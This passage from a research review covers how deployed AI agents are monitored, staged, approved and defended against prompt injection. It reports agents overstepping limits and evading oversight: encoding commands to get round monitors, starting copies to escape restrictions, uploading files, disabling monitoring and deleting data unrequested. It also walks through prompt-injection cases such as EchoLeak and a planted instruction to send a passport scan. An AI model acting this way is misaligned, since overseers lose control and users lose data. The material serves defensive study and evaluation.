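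Halting the whole fleet is the last resort, for a serious fault whose cause nobody knows yet. This can do harm, because an agent halted after cancelling Thursday's flight but before booking Friday's would leave its user without a seat. A gentler halt lets each agent finish or reverse its current step and blocks it from starting another. But if agents are leaking private files, the company must stop them immediately.

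Somebody also has to have the authority to do this at any hour. In a Cisco survey of 2,050 technical staff, 38% said their organisation had not clearly defined who owns AI monitoring, and only 58% said it could effectively monitor for hallucinations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*. Cisco sells monitoring software and so benefits from such findings, but they are plausible.

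### Clio and what followed it

Monitoring at this scale means examining millions of private conversations. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduced a tool that summarises them without staff reading them. The company renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

In *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a model answers a fixed question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Clio groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a further check removes summaries that still contain private information. Analysts see only the remaining summaries and figures about the groups, such as their size. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the categories with 94% accuracy.

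Grouping conversations can reveal a pattern that no single conversation would. Clio detected many accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, found a coordinated spam operation and removed the accounts. The same method would pick out the unwanted subscriptions, although this case involved misuse rather than a failing agent. When Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024, it ran Clio on the computer-use sessions to look for risks it had not foreseen.

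Anthropic relaxes Clio's privacy protections when it uses the tool for safety. In those runs, Clio skips the final privacy check and allows results to be linked to accounts, and a few authorised employees may read conversations that it flags. It also keeps small groups, because the rule that hides a group of three people would also hide a failure that affected only three. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare events and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

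Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) applied the method to 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Claude judged about 0.8% of the calls to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the share could be quite different for agents that shop or answer mail.

The study also describes limits on what a provider can see. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, its own product, but has no reliable way to tell which requests from a customer's agent belong together. It might receive an agent's mistaken order and the apology that followed as two unrelated calls. The customer has the full trace, but only for its own users. Anthropic recommends that companies invest in monitoring after release, and that the industry develop ways to link such requests while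 preserving privacy.

In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, design their own studies with the tool, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that people had delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of its conversations. This conflicts less with the 0.8% figure than it seems to, because most of the steps in a consequential task are reading and drafting.

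The pilot showed that such strong privacy protection can make errors hard to catch. A badly worded question can put conversations into misleading groups, and nobody is allowed to read the conversations to check. Anthropic removed one question's results from the Oxford study because it strongly suspected this had happened. To repair an agent, a company will eventually need someone to read some actual traces.

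### OpenAI's monitor for its own staff

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model, and it received everything the agent had seen and done, including its hidden reasoning. More serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes. Over five months, the system had examined tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

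Some agents had encoded their commands in a way that got round monitors, or started other copies of themselves to escape restrictions. Others had tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI thought the agents were too eager to finish their users' tasks, and reported no sign that they had other aims.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read properly. Human review looks much more practical at that rate than at the half a million alarms a day in this report's opening example. But these users are employees who mostly use the agents for code, on systems where their employer can keep full logs. A monitor for a public agent would have to handle strangers' medical letters and family arguments, as well as users who attack it on purpose.

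The number of alerts also doesn't show how many failures occurred. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported, along with other cases, but this is an easy test to pass because employees report only what they notice. Just under 0.1% of the traffic was also outside the monitor's coverage, which could be nearly 20,000 runs if the total was 20 million. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had disabled or disrupted monitoring during two internal coding tasks, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną*.

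### Staged release

In a staged release, also called a canary release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users first and compares its failures with the old version's. Staged releases have become more important because a change may go out before anyone has read it. paddo cites data on 22,000 developers in which changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%, and points out that something other than review has to catch the faults in those changes.

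The rarer a failure is, the more tasks the company needs. Suppose the old version fails on one task in 10,000 and the new one on two. The company wants a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing has changed, counting apparent improvements as well as apparent declines. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. The usual formula for the number of graded tasks in each group is

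n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002, n is about 235,000. The company would then expect roughly 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one. With only 10,000 tasks in each group it would expect one and two, a difference that chance produces all the time.

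The table compares a service with 100 million tasks a day, which gives the new version 1% of them, with a firm that has 1,000 tasks a day and splits them evenly between the old and new versions.

| Rise in failures | Graded tasks in each group | Large service | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | Under 6 hours | About 15 months |
| From 1 to 10 in 10,000 | 10,600 | 15 minutes | 3 weeks |
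| From 1 to 2 in 100 | 2,300 | 3 minutes | 5 days |

So the small firm can notice that a new version is much worse, or that a common failure has become more common, but it can't detect within a year that a rare failure has become twice as frequent. By then it will have changed models several times. It has to rely partly on the model's developer, which can pool the experience of thousands of such firms but doesn't know what each firm's agent is supposed to do.

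If the large service released the new version to everyone, the doubling would cause about 2,350 extra failures in those six hours. Staging the release to 1% of traffic reduces that to about 24.

The large service should still wait longer than the table suggests, because people ask for different things on a Monday morning than on a Saturday night, and some tasks take days to finish. A company that repeats the test every hour and stops at the first bad result will also get false alarms much more than 5% of the time.

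The calculation assumes that the grader makes no mistakes. If the grader caught every real failure but also marked 0.5% of successful tasks as failures, each group would need about 8 million tasks, because the errors would make the difference between the groups harder to detect. People could avoid most of this increase by checking the tasks the grader flags. In two groups of 235,000 tasks, they would have about 2,400 to check, which would take 40 hours at a minute each.

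Staging also doesn't help with the rarest disasters. One that happens once in 10 million tasks would happen ten times a day across the whole service, but a full day at 1% of traffic would probably include none. The company therefore has to keep watching after everyone has the new version.

### Privacy and the cost of grading

An agent's trace is more revealing than a chat. It can contain bank pages, private files and the user's mail, including messages from people who never agreed to any company's terms. Summaries such as Clio's reduce the number of employees who see this material, but the summaries might leak.

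In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical histories of invented patients in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic had commissioned a team at Imperial College London to audit the summaries from the pilot, and the team could not identify any user in two weeks of work. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker and that only formal, mathematical guarantees would be enough. Both results can be right, since the audit examined one set of published summaries and the attack tested what the design would allow. Anthropic says attacks of this general kind are possible but far too difficult to justify the reward. That may be true for a study of how people use chatbots, but the reward would be larger if the summaries covered agents with access to bank accounts.

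Some monitoring needs much less private data. A company can count errors, retries and cancelled orders without anyone reading a message, and then ask for access to traces only where the counts look wrong. This would miss failures that don't affect the counts, so each company has to weigh privacy against detecting more failures.

Grading a sample of tasks would probably cost little. A Clio run cost $48.81 for 100,000 conversations in 2024, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, grading the 470,000 tasks in the staged release would cost about $230. Agents' traces are much longer than chats, though, and judging whether an agent did the right thing is harder than naming a topic. If grading a trace cost a hundred times as much, grading those tasks would cost about $23,000, a small expense for a large company. At that higher price, grading all 100 million tasks would cost nearly $5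 million a day.

Most companies will therefore grade a sample of ordinary tasks and look more closely at tasks that involve money, messages or deletion. Watching everything with a strong model, as OpenAI does for its staff, is a bigger commitment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an August 2026 interview quoted on the blog thezvi that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to new monitoring systems and alignment research.

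### Harm before the repair

Monitoring after the fact can't prevent the first failure. A review within 30 minutes would have come too late to stop the deletion at PocketOS, though early enough to undo it under the 48-hour delay that Railway later introduced. A company needs to find a fault while its users can still reverse the damage, so monitoring works much better alongside the delays and separate backups that supporters of fixed limits ask for.

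Some actions leave no time for repair. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results to GitHub against instructions, OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method and used it, and later record entries cite it. This did little harm, but a customer list posted there would have spread in the same way. If 0.8% of actions really are irreversible, a service that takes 100 million actions a day takes 800,000 irreversible ones. Most will be emails with nothing wrong in them, but a rollback cannot undo the harmful ones.

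Fairness is also a concern, because the users who meet a fault first suffer for everyone else's benefit. A staged release keeps their number small, but the company usually picks them without asking. It could ask for volunteers, but they would probably be enthusiasts who use agents differently from other people, which would make the comparison less informative. The people who receive messages from the volunteers' agents would also not have agreed to take part.

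## Do users or reviewer models stop more dangerous actions?

A reviewer model stops plainly dangerous commands far more often than a person clicking through approval prompts does. When the danger depends on what the user meant, it is much less clear which does better, because nobody seems to have tested both on the same ambiguous cases. Most of the direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells one of the reviewer models.

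### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

In August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment, not on projects of their own. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approval did no damage, since only the text of the prompt had changed.)

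The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
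| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's blocks would therefore raise the total only from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed. The six commands that only the testers refused are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign in them that people tend to catch what the reviewer misses.

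Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue, but the evidence would be stronger if the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it did. The testers who got through 50 prompts may simply have been those who clicked through them fastest.

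The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. Someone whose own database is at risk may read more carefully than someone paid to finish a session, although people who know they are being evaluated also tend to take more care. Real users would have to refuse more than six times as many of these commands as the testers did to match auto mode, and having something at stake seems unlikely to make that much difference.

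But clearly dangerous commands are also easier for the reviewer to catch, since it only has to recognise them. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the experiment used. If there were only a dozen, the 89% measures auto mode's performance on just those, however many testers took part. Anthropic also doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's false-block rate was 0.4% in March, though, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the result.

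### Who gets the last word

The figure of 943 applies only if either the tester or auto mode can stop a command. If auto mode had instead passed each suspicious command to the tester for a decision, and the testers had answered as they did, only 137 commands would have been stopped, because the testers would have approved the other 800. A warning might have made the testers more careful, though.

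In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tried a similar arrangement with 113 people in the United States who don't work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

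One group of users decided on every action and stopped 59.6% of the unrequested ones. For a second group, a model first sorted the actions, letting eight through and sending ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. These users had fewer prompts to read, yet they approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions. If the model had blocked the ten actions it flagged, it would have stopped all seven unrequested ones, but also three of the 11 that the day's tasks required.

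A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions. People in all three groups felt similarly in control.

These percentages don't measure how well people spot danger. An unrequested action is no longer unauthorised once the user knowingly approves it, according to the argument from consent. Most participants were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight, but far fewer let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Consent is a less convincing explanation for the 16 of 44 people in the second group who approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, though the deletion was only simulated.

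Yan's participants refused a much larger share than Anthropic's testers did, possibly because Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, with the amount or the recipient, while the testers had to read commands. The people and tasks differed too much to be sure, but the 13.6% isn't enough to conclude that nobody can use a prompt well.

### Attention in real work

Claude Code's real users have something at stake, yet they approve 97% of permission prompts, up from an earlier figure of 93% that the security newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes. Most prompts are harmless, so neither figure measures how many dangerous commands users miss. Users reject 39% of plans, but often because they prefer another approach, so this rate doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step in a plan.

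Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off, and Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Independent researchers have found similar habits by asking developers. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use agents at work and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeats the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

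The same survey suggests that people still check some requests carefully. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges than at others. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the whole C drive, a request that a tired user might still notice. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment mostly approved clearly dangerous commands, so people may overestimate how carefully they check.

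Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't only because heavy users hear about more incidents and also click through more prompts.

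Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. This may be because a diff gives them something concrete to check, or because careful people are more likely to inspect diffs.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users may still supervise their agents, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, as reported by Resilient Cyber, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted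 it.

The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was a very heavy user and may have used automatic approval from the start. Anthropic also points out that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to suit themselves. Users who approve each action can object at the prompt without interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may replace objections that users would otherwise have made there.

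Interrupting works well when an agent is heading in the wrong direction, because a user can still correct a misunderstanding after ten minutes. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that 65% step in because the agent has misunderstood the task, and 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Users can't interrupt a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

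Anthropic argued in February that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its later experiment supports this, at least for people who face a long series of approval prompts. The company would rather ensure that people can monitor an agent and step in when needed. Nobody has shown that interruptions prevent much serious harm either, though the approach sounds sensible.

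### Harm in flagged sessions

The best evidence about harm comes from real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Anthropic used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the severity of harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

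Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. As an invented example, suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so manual approval would be slightly safer. This could happen if the systems flag attempts as well as results, because they would then flag many sessions in which auto mode had blocked the dangerous step. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

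The users also chose their own modes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so users who followed this advice would have had more chances to cause serious damage in manual mode. But auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping, which gives it more chances to do harm in each session. The result is encouraging for auto mode, but it doesn't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

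### An 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a shared computer cluster, restart services or clear out stored files. They varied how vague the request was, how many things it might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For each request, a fixed rule determined what the user had authorised.

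For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster where jobs with similar names belong to other tickets or people. Across all the requests, the agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the rule allowed. Auto mode blocked 27 of these and missed 115 (81%). It also wrongly blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions (19.8%).

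The reviewer never examined 51 of the 115 actions it missed, which explains part of the gap. These were edits to files inside the project folder. In the test, that folder held lists of jobs and stored files, and when the usual command was missing, the agent edited the list instead. Fewer real projects are probably set up this way, but in those that are, the reviewer would not examine such edits. The reviewer also missed 64 of the 91 actions it did examine (70.3%).

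The rest of the gap probably comes mainly from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 17% miss rate from March came from ordinary work, whereas the researchers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode's reviewer can't easily tell these targets apart, because it doesn't see the result when the agent looks up who owns a job. The researchers say the two figures don't contradict each other.

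Results depend on which cases are tested. In the Caper experiments, Wu and colleagues also ran the six existing systems, including auto mode with its substitute reviewer, on 682 coding tasks with a possible harm built into each. Between 14.8% and 21.2% of the tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. These percentages include tasks where the agent never attempted anything harmful, so they aren't miss rates and can't be compared directly with the 81%.

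A strict rule about what the user authorised can also make a reviewer look worse than it is, because the rule gives a definite answer even where people would not. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) asked three people to judge whether 106 actions in invented office tasks were authorised. For 28 of the actions, there was no clear majority for yes or no. For the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark's answer 92% of the time.

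The 81% figure is several months old, and Anthropic has since tightened auto mode's consent rules and given the reviewer more information. The figure also doesn't show whether users would do better, because the researchers didn't give the cases to people. A user knows which ticket is hers and might notice a colleague's name in a prompt, but she might also approve a string like "job-dev-4819-x" without checking the number.

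### A fair comparison

A randomised trial on real accounts could settle most of this. Anthropic could assign each account at random to manual approval or auto mode, then count serious harm across all sessions, not just flagged ones. Some people would switch modes, so the analysis should compare accounts by the mode they were assigned, not the mode they used. Otherwise it would again compare people who had chosen differently.

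Outsiders should grade the harm from each session without knowing which mode it used. They would need to see what the user asked for and what happened, with private details removed where possible. In unclear cases they should also ask the user, since even careful graders disagree about whether an action was authorised. The trial should also count blocked harmless actions and unfinished work, because a mode that blocked every action would prevent harm but finish no work.

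Suppose serious unrequested harm occurs in one session in 10,000 with manual approval and half as often in auto mode. By the formula used earlier for staged releases, each group would need about 470,000 sessions to detect the difference, and somewhat more because sessions from the same account resemble each other. A company with millions of users could supply that many, but outside graders could not read them all. The graders could instead read every session flagged by a sensitive automatic filter, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate what the filter missed.

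Such a trial would have been easier before August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes auto mode as the starting mode on every plan, so most people still on manual approval have chosen it or work for a company that has. Anthropic may also be reluctant to assign people to a mode it considers less safe.

It could instead compare auto mode alone with auto mode plus a prompt for a few severe actions, such as deleting a production database. The experiment with paid testers suggests that the extra prompt would add almost no protection. But a user who gets one plainly worded prompt a month about her own database may read it much more carefully than a tester who has just clicked through fifty.

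## Can planted instructions be kept from steering a useful agent?

Most of the evidence on users and reviewer models concerns accidental mistakes, whereas planted instructions come from someone who wants the agent to do harm. Developers can make these attacks harder, but people disagree about whether that is enough for an agent that reads strangers' messages and can also send files or spend money.

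### Never solved, or rare enough

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that planted instructions may never be "totally mitigated". He compares them with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to send their own command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything that came before. Developers can train the model to rank instructions above data, mark the data, or scan it for attacks. David C thinks such methods lower the risk, but he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" planted instructions.

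In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries warn that attackers could use phishing emails to make a mail-reading agent download malware. The agencies recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, and not giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data, according to TechTarget's *News brief*.

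Some of this caution is justified because attackers can try many times. If a planted instruction works once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries 1,000 different versions has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Someone who sends a single version to a million mailboxes succeeds with about 1,000 of them. A company can limit the attempts somewhat by watching for failed ones. David C recommends this because attackers usually need to refine an attack, and refused tool calls may give them away. But an attacker can also practise on his own account and mailbox, where he looks much like any other customer.

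OpenAI expects the problem to persist but still thinks the products are worth releasing. Its browser Atlas, which includes an agent, came out in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reports that several researchers then showed how a few hidden words could change what the agent did. In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how the company trains automated attackers to find weaknesses so it can fix them before criminals use them. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but that quick fixes can "materially reduce real-world risk over time" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*). The comparison with scams is reasonable, since people bank online despite fraud because it is rare enough and banks often refund the victims.

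Some of Anthropic's staff have made stronger claims. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said in a conversation with Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that Anthropic should have called its August announcement about auto mode "defeating the lethal trifecta", Willison's term for an agent that has private data, reads strangers' text and can send information out. Willison replied that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. In the meantime, he is looking for ways to run agents without access to anything that could do harm.

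### EchoLeak

In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and documents. The researchers who found it called it EchoLeak. Collard writes in *Beware the poisoned prompt* that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant leak sensitive documents without the user clicking on anything, while she thought she was just getting a summary of her inbox.

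An attacker needed little more than an employee's email address, so a spammer's address list would have given him targets at thousands of companies. Copilot's customers all depended on one service that Microsoft ran, whereas with ordinary office software some would have had an older version without the flaw.

Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it reported that no customers were affected. OpenAI hopes such cases will go this way. But this outcome depended on honest researchers finding the flaw before a criminal did. The repair also closed only one route for planted instructions, and Copilot still has to read strangers' emails to be useful.

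### Forwarding a document

People who don't want to rely on a model to recognise attacks try to build the agent so that deceiving it achieves little. Suppose a user tells her agent, "My accountant has emailed to ask for a document. Please send it to her." The accountant's email asks for last year's tax return, but it also quotes an older message in which an attacker has planted an instruction to send a scan of the user's passport to an outside address. An ordinary agent might obey that instruction.

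Willison proposed dividing this work between two models in 2023. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, explain how this dual-model pattern works. In the accountant's case it would go like this:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads the email.
2. It asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to read the email and name the document.
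3. Ordinary software stores the answer under a label such as $DOC. The privileged model asks the software to send $DOC to the accountant without learning what the label stands for.
4. The software finds the real file and sends it.

The planted line can't add a step to this plan, because the only model that reads it can't act. But it might cause the quarantined model to name the passport scan, and then the accountant would receive a document she never asked for. If the plan also takes the address from the email rather than the user's contacts, the scan would go to the attacker instead.

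Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such patterns. All of them follow the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They would apply to the accountant's email roughly as follows.

| Pattern | What happens | What the planted line can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of commands and never receives their results | Nothing, but the agent can't learn which document to send |
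| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its steps before it reads the email | Change which file the agent sends, or the message with it |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads the email and picks one entry from a fixed list of document types | Make the model pick the wrong type |
| Dual model | One model plans and another reads | Change which file the agent sends |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before any software opens the email | Change which file the agent sends |
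| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request once the agent has acted on it | As much as before, since this pattern protects against text in the request itself |

These restrictions needn't make a mail assistant much less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the assistant can usually plan its steps in advance, because a stranger's text should rarely decide them. For agents that are supposed to do anything a user asks, they think reliable guarantees against planted instructions are unlikely as long as the agents and their defences rely on current language models.

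David C passes on a simpler rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that an agent's powers should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. This would protect the passport scan, but it would also stop the agent from sending the tax return, because an accountant can't normally open files on her client's computer.

### CaMeL's labels

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, adds a check on the data itself. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, includes a short account of the original system. With the accountant's email, CaMeL would work like this:

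1. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of the language Python. The program finds the accountant's email, has a quarantined model name the document, fetches that file and sends it to the accountant's address in the user's contacts.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The accountant may read the tax return, but only the user may read the passport scan.
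4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a written policy. Here the policy lets a file go only to people who may read it. If the planted line has swapped the files, the interpreter refuses to send the scan to the accountant or to anyone else.

This protection depends on how well the files are labelled. If the user has labelled her whole finance folder as readable by the accountant, a planted instruction can still get the agent to send him a payslip instead of the tax return. Someone also has to label the files, and most people have never done that.

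*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to agents that give work to other agents. Planted text still can't add a step to the overall plan, but it can influence which of the planned steps an agent takes. If the plan is to send urgent documents immediately and save the others as drafts, an attacker can make his email look urgent.

Tracking labels correctly is hard because a program can reveal private data by skipping a step. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a program that starts with a public note reading "rich" and changes it only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that step, so CaMeL leaves the note labelled as public, and anyone who reads the unchanged note learns that the balance is high.

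Garby and colleagues built a small programming language in which labels follow the data through cases like this. They gave a computer-checked proof that data a program isn't allowed to use can't influence its protected results, although it may affect whether the program finishes. A developer still has to label the sources correctly and put checks on the dangerous tools. A program can declare an untrusted value trustworthy, which they call endorsement. The guarantee then no longer covers bad instructions in that value, though it still covers secrets.

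### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

Researchers tested many of these systems on AgentDojo, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also used for AgentCap. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives simulated agents 97 tasks involving office work, Slack, travel and banking, and combines them with attackers' goals to create 629 security cases. In each case, ordinary code checks the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. The benchmark doesn't use a model to grade the results because the model might also obey the planted instructions.

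The two scores have to be considered together, because an agent that does nothing is perfectly safe but useless. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. The 16 tasks and nine attacks make 144 pairs. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that the user's task would never include. For example, the attack may require a money transfer when the user has only asked for a summary of her spending. A fixed plan defeats most such attacks without any labels, so the other 47 pairs are a better test of label checks.

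With its policy checks off, CaMeL still stopped most attacks, though with one model, attacks succeeded in three of 141 runs on the harder pairs. With the checks on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But even when there was no attack, it completed only 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with the checks on, about half as many as with them off. TypeGuard, a system from another group, had the same problem on the Slack tasks, completing 15 of 21 without its policies and eight with them. CaMeL completed seven of 21 under the same conditions.

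One of the banking tasks illustrates the drop. The user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. The account number comes from the file, so it is untrusted, and a strict policy refuses to send money there. Randori can mark the file's contents as trusted and pay the bill. It completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and only two of 1,296 attacks against Randori succeeded.

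Both of those successes came from the same pair of task and attack, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker replaced the file's contents. Labels record where a bill came from, but that doesn't show whether it is honest. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack but couldn't do the task. One of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation was of the same kind, and Garby and colleagues think this is about as far as such defences can go. If a user tells her agent to do whatever a message asks, whoever wrote the message can act with her authority, and no arrangement of models can determine whether she should have trusted them with it.

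The loss of usefulness can be much smaller in coding, where software can often predict what a job will need. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested CapScope in *Authority Is Not a String*. Before the agent opens any files, CapScope sets the maximum permissions for the task from the user's request and the file names, then gives each sub-agent only some of these permissions. A sub-agent that runs tests may find planted text in their output, but it has no permission to edit the program. The agent carried out the planted action in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 under three looser arrangements. It completed 68 of 75 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 under the other arrangements.

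That is a very good tradeoff, though the evidence comes from only five Python tasks. CapScope isn't designed to keep data secret, and a sub-agent can still misuse any permission it has. Bouras and colleagues recommend using a sandbox as well.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code doesn't separate planning from reading in these ways. Anthropic relies on a model that resists planted instructions, a filter that scans incoming text and adds a warning when the text looks like an attack, and auto mode's reviewer. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well this works, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were public on 17 July 2026.

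Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

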